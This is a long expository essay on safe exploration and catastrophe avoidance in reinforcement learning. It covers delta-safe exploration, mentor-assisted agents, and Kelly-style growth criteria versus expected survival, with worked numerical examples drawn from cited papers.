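Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let an agent explore only where it can probably get back. They compare the agent to a skier who avoids a valley with no lift. They call an MDP ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, whereas ergodicity in the other sense means that time and ensemble averages are equal. A house with two rooms and an open door between them is ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, even if one room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. But if an agent starts in either room with equal probability and its policy is to stay there, its time average is either 1 or 0, while the ensemble average is ½. Baumann and colleagues show that for a fixed policy in a finite MDP, rewards become ergodic in this second sense in the long run if the policy always ends up in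 the same set of recurring states and does not move through them in a fixed cycle.

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent represents its belief about how the world works as probabilities over possible MDPs. Someone may recall it at a random time. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if, upon recall, a return policy exists that brings the agent home with probability at least δ. The agent chooses the δ-safe policy that is best for exploring.

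They considered simpler definitions of safety and found a counterexample to each. A list of safe states is not enough, because the risk may depend on how often the agent visits them. Knowing that some way back exists is not enough either, because an agent that is sure one of two paths leads back, but doesn't know which, may take the wrong one.

Planning with average probabilities also fails. Suppose a gate on the way home is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. In the averaged model, each push opens it with probability one half, so an agent that keeps pushing seems certain to get through. But half of all such agents will find the gate locked and push for ever. This resembles the mistake that Peters attributes to economists, because the average over possible worlds matches none of the worlds an agent could be in.

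Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel use an approximation that subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move and never overstates the chance of return. In one of their small examples, the approximation doubled the estimated risk. The agent first works out the best way back from every state, then plans its exploration subject to the safety requirement.

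The method was tested on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real height data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, had fallen after 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
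|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The safety requirement improved exploration here, but raising it above 70% made the rover learn much less. The agent makes a new plan after every step, so δ does not limit the risk of the whole expedition. If each plan carried a separate 2% risk of no return, the rover would more likely than not be stranded after 35 plans.

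An agent may be able to return from a dangerous state or get stuck in a safe one, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) checks for both safety and a way back, on a smaller area of Mars. A rover that checked only for safety soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another that checked only for a way back classified every state as reachable, including the unsafe ones. The combined method explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach.

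Requiring that an agent always be able to return also rules out good changes that are permanent. An agent in front of the two doors would open neither and earn nothing in either world, so its average regret would be 1, twice that of choosing a door by coin toss. The requirement may be right for a Mars rover, whose operators would rather keep a working rover than gamble, but it is a preference about risk that the designers have built in.

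### A budget for ruin

Designers can also state how much risk they will accept. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises expected reward subject to a limit on an expected cost. If entering a trap has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of ever entering a trap.

The delivery robot earns 90 points a trip on the direct route but is destroyed 1% of the time, while the safe route earns 80. If it has 100 deliveries to make and maximises expected reward, it takes the safe route until 11 deliveries remain, then switches to the direct route because being destroyed would now forfeit few future points. Its chance of destruction is about 10.5%. If the designers limit this to 5%, the robot can use the direct route only for the last five deliveries, at a risk of 4.9%.

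The designers could get the same behaviour by removing the limit on risk and subtracting 550 points if the robot is destroyed. The limit therefore implicitly sets a penalty for ruin, much as a utility function does, and both approaches average over possible outcomes. People may find it easier to agree that a 5% risk is acceptable than to decide how many points to subtract for a destroyed robot.

An agent can be given a constraint without knowing where the traps are. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examined two algorithms guaranteed to respect limits that are unknown at first. Both start with a policy known to be safe with some margin. The agent is also reset periodically and can observe the safety costs. An agent with only one life and no warning signs has none of these advantages.

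### Asking a mentor

A person who knew which door was good could choose it for the agent. Several researchers therefore let the agent hand some decisions to a mentor and try to limit how often it does so.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot from watching a mentor, it is more likely to let the mentor choose the next few actions. When the mentor isn't choosing, Mentee does whatever it currently thinks is best. They prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to the mentor tends to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They don't guarantee that Mentee is safe, because it may still enter a trap while doing what it wrongly thinks is best.

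Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a one in five chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor had the trap locations, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 6.7% of steps. The three other agents had no mentor, so the test shows the value of help more than the merits of Mentee's design.

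In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the advisor must never take an action that lowers the best reward obtainable in the long run, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible world and how the advisor would behave there. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

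Before each action, the agent checks every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the action must be safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. If the advisor would never take it under at least one of them, the agent delegates to the advisor. With the two doors, one delegation is enough, since the advisor opens the good one. The remaining danger is that the agent has dropped the true hypothesis because it seemed too unlikely.

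Kosoy's bound on total regret grows as H^(3/4), where H is the agent's planning horizon, and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent delegates about ten times as many decisions in total, and the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth. Delegating every decision would not reduce average regret in this way, because the advisor may choose the best action only rarely. The bounds get worse as the number of hypotheses grows, and they apply only to worlds with a finite number of states.

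### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell wanted a guarantee for agents that never see exactly the same situation twice. In their model an agent faces T rounds. In round t it observes an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has a payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. It is therefore one minus the hazard. By the chain rule of probability, the agent's chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

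μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T).

The agent's regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's own. If the mentor would survive with probability 95% and the agent with probability 93%, the regret is 0.02. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

The product looks like the wealth of a gambler whose money compounds, and Plaut and colleagues (2025) define regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two products. But the factors in these products are probabilities, whereas a gambler multiplies her actual results.

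Plaut and colleagues want both expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. They want the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the average risk per round small.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain not to survive even though the mentor certainly would. The proof draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next. If there are many more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most of them.

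For example, suppose an agent has a million rounds, divided into 10,000 sections, and 1,000 queries, and each wrong action carries a risk of at most one in 20,000. The agent makes no query in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance of surviving all million rounds is about one in 77,000, even though no single mistake is very dangerous.

Their positive result needs an assumption that they call *local generalisation*. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation x′, its chance of survival in situation x is almost as good as if it had asked:

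|μ_t(x, mentor's action at x) − μ_t(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′),

where L is some constant. The impossible example satisfies this condition too, so they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version of this assumption requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which means that a good learner who always sees the right answer afterwards makes only a limited number of mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the inputs. Another requires a finite *VC dimension*, a weaker measure of simplicity, together with inputs that are not too concentrated in a few places.

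The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In randomly chosen rounds it asks the mentor and reduces the weights of the policies that would have chosen a different action from hers. In other rounds it picks a policy at random according to the weights. It then compares the current situation with earlier ones where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar and the mentor took the same action as the policy would take now. If even the most similar of these is too different, the algorithm asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the policy's action.

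The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. The agent requires closer similarity for a longer job, so its total risk can fall as the number of rounds, T, rises. If describing a situation takes n numbers, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Regret and the number of queries per round therefore both tend to zero.

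They do so very slowly when n is large. Over a million rounds, if we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with n = 1 asks about 100,000 times, and an agent with n = 10 asks about 720,000 times. A camera image takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so n would be much larger for an agent that relies on one.

This agent only has to survive. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with traps, without resets and while querying the mentor less and less often. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that this is possible, even with infinitely many states. In the proof, a "catastrophe" is any move to states where the mentor would have been less likely to go. If the total risk of this is at most R, then over T steps the agent earns at most about R·T less than the mentor. R shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so this shortfall, called regret,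 grows more slowly than T. The number of queries also grows more slowly than T, but with n = 10 it is still about 530,000 in a million steps.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it must measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and reliable detection of unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's performance. If she runs a constant risk in every round, she will almost surely cause a catastrophe in a long enough job, and an agent that only matches her has no regret. They would like to find methods for agents without a mentor. Such agents might learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning, but the present model does not include these experiences.

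## Does a growth criterion register ruin?

Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent's chance of surviving many risky steps is the product of its chances of surviving each one. The wealth of a gambler who reinvests her winnings is also a product, so a growth criterion looks like a natural objective for an agent that faces traps. It works only if a policy's growth rate falls by a reasonable amount when its risk of ruin rises. Simple calculations show when this happens.

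### Losing everything

A Kelly bettor refuses any gamble that could leave her with nothing, because its expected log wealth is minus infinity. According to *Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios* (2007), this rules out borrowing and short selling for investors if prices can rise or fall by any proportion.

Maximizing expected log wealth rules out any bet that risks ruin, which is a strong safeguard for someone who can always keep her money in cash. It fails when every option carries some risk of ruin. Suppose a self-driving car must choose between two roads, and a wreck counts as zero wealth. The chance of a wreck is one in a million on the first road and one in two on the second. Expected log wealth is minus infinity on both, so the criterion cannot rank them, even though the first is far safer.

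An obvious fix is to count zero wealth as some tiny positive sum. Suppose a bettor with $100 must choose between two gambles. Gamble A has a 99% chance of leaving her with $200 and a 1% chance of leaving her with nothing. Gamble B has a 99.9% chance of leaving her with $150 and a 0.1% chance of leaving her with nothing. If we count nothing as one cent, the expected gain in log wealth is 0.594 for A and 0.396 for B, so A ranks higher. B ranks higher only if we count nothing as less than about three trillionths of a dollar. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary number, and choosing that number amounts to choosing a utility for ruin.

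### Having to stop with money left

Many people are ruined well before their wealth reaches zero, because a broker closes an account that has lost too much or a lender calls in a loan. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) study a bettor who faces this risk in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*. Before the first of T bets, she chooses a fixed fraction of her wealth to stake on each one, aiming to maximize her expected log wealth at the end. If her wealth falls to a threshold L, she must stop, and she keeps only a smaller sum S. In their main example, L is $100, S is $10, and she has a 55% chance of winning each even-money bet, so the Kelly fraction is 10%.

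Let W₀ be her starting wealth, and write d = ln(W₀/L) for her distance from the threshold and c = ln(L/S) for the size of the drop when she hits it. In the limit of many small bets, Zhang and colleagues prove that the barrier changes her expected log wealth by

−c·P − m·R.

P is the probability that she hits the barrier within the T bets, m is her growth rate per bet, and R is the average number of bets she misses because she had to stop. The first term is the loss from the drop, and the second is the growth she loses afterwards. Both P and R rise with her stake. Her growth rate peaks at the Kelly fraction, so a slightly smaller stake barely lowers it and makes both losses smaller. Her best stake is therefore below the Kelly fraction whenever she could hit the barrier within the T bets.

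So the criterion does register this kind of ruin. The trouble comes when the game is long. P then settles at q, the probability of ever hitting the barrier, which is the drawdown law for a Kelly bettor again:

q = (L/W₀)^(2/k − 1),

where k is her stake as a multiple of the Kelly fraction. The first term stops growing once it reaches c·q, while the growth she can expect keeps increasing with T. In the limit, her best stake is whatever maximises

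m·(1 − q),

the growth rate multiplied by the chance of never having to stop. The residual S has dropped out.

In the paper's example, her long-run stake is 6.8% if she starts with $272 (d = 1) and 8.3% if she starts with $739 (d = 2). Someone who saw her stake 6.8% and didn't know about the barrier would think she had power utility with a risk aversion η of about 1.5, although she is maximising log wealth.

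At a stake of 6.8%, she has a 14% chance of eventually hitting the barrier, according to the formula for q. In a long enough game, she accepts this risk whether she would be left with $99 or one cent. The table uses the paper's formulas to show, for several residuals, how many bets it takes for expected growth to offset the drop.

| Residual | Expected one-off cost, c·q | Bets needed to make up for it |
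|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.33 | 84 |
| $1 | 0.65 | 168 |
| One cent | 1.31 | 336 |
| A billionth of a cent | 4.24 | about 1,090 |
| Nothing | infinite | never |

Under the logarithmic criterion, a bettor in a long game should stake 6.8% if a disaster would leave her a billionth of a cent, but should not bet at all if it would leave her nothing, even though the two outcomes are practically the same. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything rules out the bet. Any smaller disaster carries a finite penalty, and its size matters less and less as the game gets longer.

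The best stake does depend on the residual in shorter games. Wealth rarely reaches the barrier within a few bets, so the best stake for a very short game is close to Kelly's. In the main example, the best stake falls as the game lengthens to a few hundred bets, because ruin becomes more likely. It then rises slowly in longer games, as the loss at the barrier becomes small relative to growth. With $272 and a $10 residual, it is still 6.82% for a game of 25,600 bets, slightly below its limit of 6.84%. The stake approaches its limit from below when the residual S is smaller than L²/W₀, which is about $37 here, and from above when S is larger.

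Being stopped can even benefit a bettor. In an example from Zhang and colleagues with a residual of $90, a bettor with about $105 stakes 22% of it, more than twice the Kelly fraction. If she loses, her wealth drops to about $82, but she then receives the $90 residual. She gains much as the owners of a limited company gain from not having to pay all its debts. This happens only if wealth can jump past the barrier instead of touching it.

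These results assume that she can't change her stake after the first bet. Nielsen (2013), in *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule*, considers a trader who can adjust it. Hedge funds commonly dismiss traders who lose about 25% in a year. With a permanent limit of this kind, Nielsen's solution is to ignore the money below the limit and stake the Kelly fraction of the rest. The bettor with $272 would treat only $172 as her capital and stake $17.20. On the 55% coin, each bet multiplies that capital by 1.1 or 0.9, so it never reaches zero if money is infinitely divisible.

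Her long-run growth rate is then the full Kelly rate, and she has no risk of having to stop. As her wealth grows, however, it ends up about 37% lower than if she had bet the Kelly fraction of everything with no barrier. A long-run growth rate does not reflect this one-off loss either, and here that leads to sensible advice. But it would lead to the same advice if she started with $100.10 and could risk only ten cents of it. Nielsen warns of a "dead zone" just above the limit, where a trader takes so little risk that she gets stuck. For example, if a trader starts with $100 and a limit of $75, then falls to $80, she has $5 left above the limit instead of $25. At Kelly growth on the 55% coin, she would typically need about 320 bets to get back to $100.

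A gambler can protect herself this way because she can bet as little as she likes. A robot that must either cross a road or stay where it is has no such option.

### Average risk and total risk

If an agent can't scale its risks down, its survival depends on how they add up. Suppose its hazard at step t is 1/t, starting from step 2. Its chance of surviving to step T is

½ · ⅔ · ¾ · … · (T − 1)/T = 1/T,

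because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. If the hazard is 1/t² instead, a similar cancellation gives (T + 1)/(2T), which approaches one half.

A growth criterion would rank these agents by the average log of their survival chance per step, or equivalently by the geometric mean of those chances.

| Hazard at step t | Survival to step 1,000 | Survival to step 1,000,000 | Geometric mean over 1,000 steps | Limit of geometric mean |
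|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.9931 | 1 |
| 1/t² | 50.05% | 50.00005% | 0.9993 | 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The criterion gives all three agents the same long-run score, although the first is certain to die, the second has an even chance of dying and the third is immortal. This is because the geometric mean of the per-step survival probabilities tends to 1 whenever the hazard tends to zero, but the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the hazards, each below one, have a finite sum. A growth criterion does separate constant hazards, ranking 1% a step above 2%. But an agent that learns to avoid traps should have a falling hazard, so a long-run growth rate can't distinguish an agent that learned in time from one that learned too late.

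*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses a geometric mean for a different purpose. In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses among k options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. The paper's example is a clinical trial in which each new patient receives one of k drugs. It defines *Nash regret* as the average reward of the best drug minus the geometric mean of the patients' expected rewards. A geometric mean drops sharply if a few patients have very low expected rewards, so the measure discourages careless experiments on the first people in the trial. The paper's algorithm keeps Nash regret to roughly √(k·log T/T) over T patients.

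Plaut and colleagues explain that if each reward were the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, this guarantee would make the average chance of catastrophe per round go to zero, whereas they want the *total* chance to go to zero. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the bound allows a Nash regret of about 0.043. If the best arm is perfectly safe, the agent's geometric mean may then be as low as 0.957 a round, which gives it a chance of about e^−439 of surviving all 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the permitted regret falls to 0.0053, but the corresponding chance of survival also falls, to about e^−5,270.

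This is a problem when a single agent plays every round and has to survive each one, but not in a clinical trial, where one patient's death does not prevent the next from being cured.

Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, raises another problem with Nash regret. Nash regret averages each patient's reward over imagined repetitions of the trial before taking the geometric mean, but a real trial happens once. Ghosh instead takes the geometric mean along each run, then averages over runs.

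The order of averaging makes a large difference when a mistake yields zero reward. Suppose one drug cures everybody and the other cures nobody. A doctor tosses a coin to choose the drug for the first of 1,000 patients and gives the right drug to everyone afterwards. The first patient's expected reward is one half and everyone else's is 1, so the geometric mean is 0.9993 and Nash regret is only 0.0007. In Ghosh's version, half of all runs contain a zero and so have a geometric mean of zero. The other half have a geometric mean of 1, so the average over runs and the regret are both one half.

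Ghosh proves that if the best arm has a mean of 1 and another has a mean of zero, the regret in this version is at least the probability that the learner ever tries the bad arm. No learner that must try every arm can do well, so Ghosh has to assume that every arm's mean is above some positive floor. The level of the floor hardly affects the bound, because it enters only through its logarithm, in a term that shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. If one patient out of 10,000 receives a drug with a mean of one in a million and the rest receive a perfect one, the geometric mean is 0.9986, but it drops to zero if that patient's drug has a mean of zero.

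Ghosh's version gives the right answer in the two-drug example for an agent that dies at the first zero, since that agent has an even chance of survival. But in a bandit each round starts afresh, so a zero is not a trap. Barman and colleagues call a still stricter version, based on the rewards that patients actually receive, "an unreasonable metric". Even the best drug sometimes fails, and a single failure would reduce the whole trial's score to zero.

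### Survival is an expected value

An agent's probability of survival is an ensemble average, the kind of quantity that supporters of growth criteria distrust. It is the average, over all possible outcomes, of a variable that is 1 if the agent survives and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a robot has to cross a river. It can use a bridge that is equally likely to be sound, in which case it crosses safely 99% of the time, or rotten, in which case it crosses safely only 10% of the time. Or it can wade across with a 50% chance of survival. The bridge gives it

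½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.10 = 54.5%.

The bridge gives the robot a better chance of survival, but the expected log of the survival chance is −1.16 for the bridge and −0.69 for wading. An agent that maximised the expected log would therefore wade, and would treat the bridge as no better than a known 31.5% chance of survival. Out of every 1,000 such robots, about 45 more would be lost than if all of them took the bridge.

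Taking the bridge is still the better choice when the crossing is repeated. Over ten rivers, each with its own bridge, a robot that always takes the bridge survives with probability 0.545¹⁰, or 0.23%, compared with 0.10% for one that always wades. In a typical sequence half the bridges are sound, and the robot that takes them all has only about a one in 105,000 chance of surviving. Most of the 0.23% comes from lucky sequences in which nearly all the bridges are sound. Peters's coin has the same structure, since a few lucky players account for most of the expected wealth. The typical player never receives that wealth, so the average misleads her. The 0.23%, however, is the robot's own chance of surviving all ten rivers, so it has no reason to go by the typical sequence instead.

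Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, show that maximising an expected product and maximising an expected logarithm can require different actions in an MDP. Their agent chooses once. Action b multiplies its reward by 4. Action a leads to a state that multiplies the reward by 2, and from which the agent leaves with probability 3/5 or returns for another doubling with probability 2/5. The expected product for action a is

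2·(3/5) + 4·(3/5)(2/5) + 8·(3/5)(2/5)² + … = 6,

which is better than 4. But the agent makes 5/3 doublings on average under action a, and b is worth two, so b has the higher expected log. Under a, the agent ends up with only 2 in 60% of cases, 4 in 24%, and more than 4 in just 16%. Someone who cares about typical wealth should prefer b. If the numbers stood for relative chances of survival, a would be the right choice.

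An expected product can also be used when some rewards are zero. Baier and colleagues treat any state with a reward of zero as an absorbing state worth zero, and the rest of their method is unchanged. For example, suppose we add a 50% chance of a zero reward to action a and a 10% chance to action b. The expected products become 3 and 3.6, so b is now better, whereas the expected log is minus infinity for both actions and so can't rank them.

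Expected products have their own weakness when the factors can exceed 1. In another example from Baier and colleagues, a plant population grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one, with equal probability. After 100 years the average population is nearly 12 times the original, while the median is 28% of it. If the process goes on forever, the expected population grows without limit although almost every population dies out. The answer depends on whether we take the expected value first or let time run to infinity first, which is the same ambiguity that Peters found in the coin toss. This ambiguity cannot arise with survival chances, because their product never exceeds 1 and never increases, so both orders give the same result. The main reason to distrust the expected value of compounding wealth therefore does not apply to the expected value of survival.

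### The delivery robot's horizon

Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take a direct route or a safe one. A direct trip takes 10 steps and earns 90 points, with a 1% risk that the robot is destroyed. A safe trip takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. The direct route is better for a single trip, with an average of 89.1 points, but its expected total eventually falls behind that of the safe route.

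The robot makes its second trip only if it survived the first, and so on, so over n trips on the direct route it expects

89.1·(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(n−1)) = 8,910·(1 − 0.99ⁿ).

On the safe route the robot earns 80n points in n trips. The direct route's expected total is still higher after 22 trips, at 1,767 points against 1,760, but lower after 23, at 1,839 against 1,840. That expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, however long the robot works, and the safe route's total exceeds 8,910 on trip 112. Choosing the direct route is a mistake that comes from looking only one trip ahead, and the robot can correct it by looking further ahead, without using a growth rate.

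Most reinforcement-learning agents have no fixed horizon and instead use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. If the points for each trip arrive at its end, the safe route is better only when γ is above about 0.9992. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth more than twice as much as the safe one.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that maximising reward discounted by γ is equivalent to maximising total reward when something outside the agent's control ends the task with probability 1 − γ at every step. A robot with γ = 0.99 therefore behaves as if it already had nearly a 10% chance of shutting down during every direct trip, so a further 1% risk makes little difference to it. A designer who chose 0.99 only because it made training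 easier would have unintentionally made the robot treat its long-term survival as unimportant.

Even a short-sighted agent takes ruin into account when it is close. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent that maximises expected discounted reward, with no built-in aversion to risk. In one example, the agent can take 1 point for certain or a gamble that gains 24 points with probability 65% and loses 30 otherwise. The gamble gains 5.1 points on average. If the agent's score falls to zero or below, the game ends with a penalty of 100. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent takes the sure point when its score is 30 or less, because losing the gamble would end the game, and gambles when its score is higher.

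The same objective produces the opposite behaviour when ruin is certain. In another of Chen's examples, the safe action loses 16 points every time, while the gamble loses 18 on average but has a 40% chance of gaining 30. The agent will eventually reach zero whatever it does. It gambles in the 16 states closest to zero, because only a win there can delay ruin. The agent gambles near zero in all 69 examples of this declining kind. This may be reasonable for a failing business, but designers might not want it from a machine that could harm others. A growth criterion would not rule out the gamble, because every policy here ends in ruin and reaching exactly zero makes them all equally bad.

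### When time and ensemble averages stay apart

Baumann and colleagues describe absorbing states as a common source of non-ergodic rewards, because an agent that enters one can't leave. Whether this is right depends on which of their two definitions of ergodicity we use. Under the strict one, the average reward across many agents must equal each agent's long-run average at every time step, including the first. Their first theorem guarantees this if an agent can get from any state to any other, does not move in a fixed cycle, and starts in a state drawn from the long-run distribution. Under the weaker one, *asymptotic ergodicity*, the two averages need only converge over time.

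The direct route fails the strict test because the average across many robots is 89.1 points on the first trip, while each robot's own long-run average is zero. But the average across robots falls to about 33 points on the hundredth trip and 0.004 on the thousandth, and it tends to zero. This follows from the paper's second theorem, which requires only that the policy lead to a single set of recurring states, with no fixed cycle, in a finite MDP. Under the direct route, that set is the "destroyed" state. The rewards are therefore asymptotically ergodic even though the agent is sure to enter a trap.

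The gap can last if there are two or more sets of states that the agent can end up in and never leave. Suppose the robot takes the direct route ten times and the safe route from then on. It survives the risky period with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. Its long-run average is 80 points a trip if it survives and zero if it doesn't, while the average across many robots is 72.4.

The theorem does not cover the gambler who wins 51% of her one-unit bets, because her wealth has no upper limit, so she has infinitely many possible states. Zero is her only absorbing state, but her wealth may instead grow forever.

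A time average helps least in cases like these. The robot's policy of ten risky trips has two possible time averages, so we have to weight them before we can compare it with a policy that is always safe. The obvious weights are their probabilities, which give an ensemble average of 72.4, against 80 for the safe policy. The bettor in Zhang and colleagues' model also needs an ensemble average, because her growth rate is m if she never hits the barrier and zero if she does, which gives an expected value of m·(1 − q).

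Compounding is the other way to get a lasting gap. In the coin toss, a player's reward depends on the wealth she has built up so far, which the theorem does not allow. If we include her wealth in the state, the rewards fit the model again, but there are infinitely many states and her wealth never settles into a stable distribution. Some researchers train agents to maximise the long-run average reward per step. Baumann and colleagues note that these methods take an expected value before averaging over time, so in the coin toss an agent trained this way would stake everything.

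Dewanto and Gallagher describe another weakness of long-run averages, which is that the rewards an agent collects before it settles into its final set of states don't count. If the agent is bound to end up in a trap with zero reward, every policy has a long-run average of zero. Suppose our robot has only two routes, one that earns 90 points a trip with a 1% risk of destruction and one that earns 80 points with a 0.1% risk. The long-run average is zero for both, but the expected total is 8,910 points for the first route and 79,920 for the second.

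## One path or many: when the ensemble average counts

The expected total used to rank the delivery robot's routes is an average over many imagined robots. If a company has a thousand real robots and their accidents are independent, its average total per robot will be close to the expected total, so the company can sensibly plan by that figure.

Peters accepts the ensemble average in such cases, provided the participants actually share their results. He adds that time averages are limited too, because they mean nothing without a long run of similar rounds. Part of the dispute is therefore a factual question about whether and how often anyone shares the results.

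### Sharing the coin toss

In the coin toss with factors 1.5 and 0.6, a lone player who stakes everything loses about 5.1% a round. Suppose two players each toss their own coin, then put their money together and split it equally before the next round. If they start with $100 each, they each finish the round with $150 a quarter of the time, $60 a quarter of the time and $105 otherwise. Their growth rate is

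¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 = −0.002,

so they almost break even. With a third player, the group makes money.

| Players who share | Growth per round | $100 after 100 rounds at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% | $0.52 |
| 2 | −0.2% | $82 |
| 3 | 1.6% | $480 |
| 5 | 3.0% | $1,900 |
| 10 | 4.0% | $5,120 |
| No limit | 5.0% | $13,150 |

Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, derive a general formula for wealth that moves in small random steps. If expected wealth grows at rate μ and the volatility is σ, then N people who keep sharing grow at

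μ − σ²/(2N).

Sharing among N partners leaves μ unchanged but divides the growth lost to fluctuations by N. The first partner therefore provides half of the possible benefit, and each later partner adds less than the one before.

The players have to share after every round. If two of them keep separate accounts and share only at the end, their total still shrinks as fast as a lone player's in the long run. Two players who share after every round should each stake about 50% of their wealth, twice the best stake for a lone player. Their wealth then grows about twice as fast as a lone player's does at her best stake.

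After a round in which one player has $150 and the other $60, the winner has to hand over $45. If she maximises expected wealth, she has no reason to do so, because expected wealth grows by 5% a round with or without sharing. Peters and Adamou (2022), in *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*, argue that a player who keeps the money gains once, but her wealth then grows more slowly for ever if the others refuse to share with her again. Their model leaves out the cost of running the sharing arrangement, which could outweigh the benefit.

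Sharing achieves nothing if a single coin decides for everybody. The players then all have $150 or all have $60, and the group behaves like one large player. Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose one common toss decides for everyone in some share ρ of the rounds, and the players toss separately in the rest. Even a group of unlimited size then grows at only

(1 − ρ) · 0.049 − ρ · 0.053,

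which is negative once ρ exceeds about 48%. Recruiting more members cannot fix this. People who act on the same information are especially exposed, because their bets tend to win and lose together, as *Information Synergy Maximizes the Growth Rate of Heterogeneous Groups* (2023) points out.

Adamou, Berman and Peters (2020) note that growth in GDP per person is also an ensemble average. If incomes fluctuate multiplicatively, this rate is higher than the growth rate each individual achieves in the long run, so they recommend that governments report both rates.

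### Shared weather and separate luck

Biologists reached similar conclusions about lineages, meaning all the descendants who inherit a particular behaviour. A lineage multiplies by some factor each generation, so its long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of those factors, which biologists call *geometric mean fitness*.

*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) gives an example in which the weather is sunny in 80% of generations and rainy in the rest. An individual who prepares for sun has three offspring if it is sunny and none if it rains, and one who prepares for rain has the reverse. Preparing for sun gives the most offspring on average, 2.4. But if everyone faces the same weather, a lineage that always prepares for sun dies out in the first rainy generation. The fastest-growing lineage is one whose members prepare for sun with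 probability 80% and for rain with probability 20%. It multiplies by 2.4 in sunny generations and by 0.6 in rainy ones, a geometric mean of about 1.82.

The result changes if each individual's weather is independent of everyone else's. A large lineage that always prepares for sun will then multiply by very nearly 2.4 each generation, while the mixed lineage will multiply by only 2.04.

The mixed strategy is also Kelly's advice to a gambler who must bet all her money on a horse race. Tal and Tran (2020) explain in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* that she should divide it in proportion to each horse's chance of winning, whatever the odds. Biologists call such behaviour *bet-hedging*. The seeds of some desert plants, for example, germinate in different years, so one drought can't kill them all. In *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within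 generations*, Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) describe a conservative form, in which individuals accept fewer offspring on average in return for smaller fluctuations.

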